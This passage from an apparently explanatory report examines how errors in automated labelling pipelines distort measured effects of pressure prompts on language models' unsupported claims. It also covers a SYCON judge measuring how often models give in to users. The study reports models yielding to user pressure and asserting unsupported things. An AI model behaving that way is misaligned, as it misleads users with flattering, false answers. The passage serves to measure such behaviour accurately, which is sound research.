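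The choice of sample reversed a comparison between two prompts. By the reference labels, the Authority prompt led to 25 points more unsupported claims than a prompt called "Existence" in the balanced audit, but 5 points fewer among the hard cases. Crayton draws no conclusion about pressure from either figure, because the Existence prompt allows the model to answer hypothetically.

The most useful part of the study is a third audit, on matched cases. It covered 300 model-question pairs and continued each conversation with four different prompts. "Neutral" asked the model to reconsider. "Certainty-only" expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. "Confidence" added that the thing asked about exists and requested an answer without hedging. The fourth prompt told the model to assume that the thing exists and answer directly. Both raters labelled all 1,200 responses, so the results don't depend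 on assumptions about how the pipeline's errors carry over from another sample. The gaps are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Pipeline | Main rater | Pipeline minus main rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-only − Neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to +7.8) | +7.0 (+1.3 to +12.8) | +2.3 |
| Confidence − Neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (+2.1 to +11.8) | +4.3 (+0.3 to +8.5) | +10.7 |
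| Confidence − assume it exists | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | +0.3 (−3.3 to +4.0) | −19.0 |

Expressing confidence in the model raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the pipeline's labels, but by 2.3 points according to either rater's labels, and the main rater's interval includes zero. The other two gaps kept their signs, but the last is hard to interpret as an effect of pressure because the fourth prompt is in effect an instruction to play along.

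In the second row, the pipeline overstated the gap by 4.3 points relative to the main rater but by only 0.6 points relative to the second rater. The evidence that the pipeline distorted this comparison is therefore much weaker than in the first row, where the raters agree.

### A correction that was too imprecise

The matched audit also shows how well a correction would have worked without it. Crayton applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to the gap between Confidence and Neutral, using separate error rates for each prompt from the balanced audit. The gap fell from 11.3 points to 3.2, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The main rater's figure was 7.0, so the corrected gap was off by 3.8 points and the raw one by 4.3. The correction hardly improved the estimate, though its wide interval reflected the uncertainty.

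The trouble came from the small audit, which contained only 28 negatives under the Confidence prompt, 5 of which the pipeline had wrongly flagged. That gave a signed bias of +10.4 points, compared with only +4.0 in the 300 matched cases. Chance could easily explain the difference, since the interval around the first figure runs from about 2 to 19 points. Subtracting the mean errors instead, as PPI does, would give a gap of 3.0 points. Treating all the samples as independent, the interval for that gap is about −9 to +15, which is narrower but still includes zero. Both methods assume that the balanced audit represents the matched cases, which Crayton does not consider well supported.

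Correcting the raw gap with pooled error rates would have moved it further from the main rater's figure. Dividing it by the J of 0.86 from the balanced audit gives 13 points, and dividing by the J of 0.52 from the hard cases gives 22, three times the main rater's figure.

### Models as the reference

No person labelled any of these responses, so the "errors" are disagreements with another model. The two raters differed on only 4.75% of the 1,200 matched responses, which is reassuring, but they could share mistakes. If the main rater's rate could be off by five points under each prompt, only the last of the three gaps would be certain to keep its sign. The gap between Confidence and Neutral could then be anywhere from −3 to +17 points. Changing as few as 21 of the 600 labels behind that gap could erase it.

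The highest false-alarm rate has even less evidence behind it, because it comes from the "Spontaneous" condition, which the second rater did not label in the balanced audit. However, Crayton also had Claude Sonnet 5 grade the same responses. In that condition, Claude flagged only one response that the main rater considered negative, while the pipeline flagged seven. This suggests that most of the seven were real mistakes by the pipeline, although Claude was also one of the models under test.

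A side result gives stronger statistical evidence of unequal errors than the main study. Crayton wrote a separate judge for SYCON, which tests whether models give in to a user over several turns, and compared it with the main rater on 900 turns. The judge's sensitivity was 36% under a neutral prompt (65 of 183 positives) and 69% under a prompt similar to Existence (170 of 246). The 95% interval for that difference would exclude zero even if all the turns in a conversation were perfectly correlated.

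If each of the three conditions had 300 turns, the main rater found that models gave in on 61% of the neutral turns and 82% of the others, a gap of 21 points. Counting only the judge's correct positives would make the gap 35 points, and its 21 false positives could raise or lower that by at most 7 points. The judge therefore inflated the gap to between 28 and 42 points. The two raters agreed less well on these conversations (kappa 0.635), so the true gap is less certain than the difference between the judge and the main rater. The judge was Crayton's own, so its errors aren't evidence about the results that SYCON's creators published.
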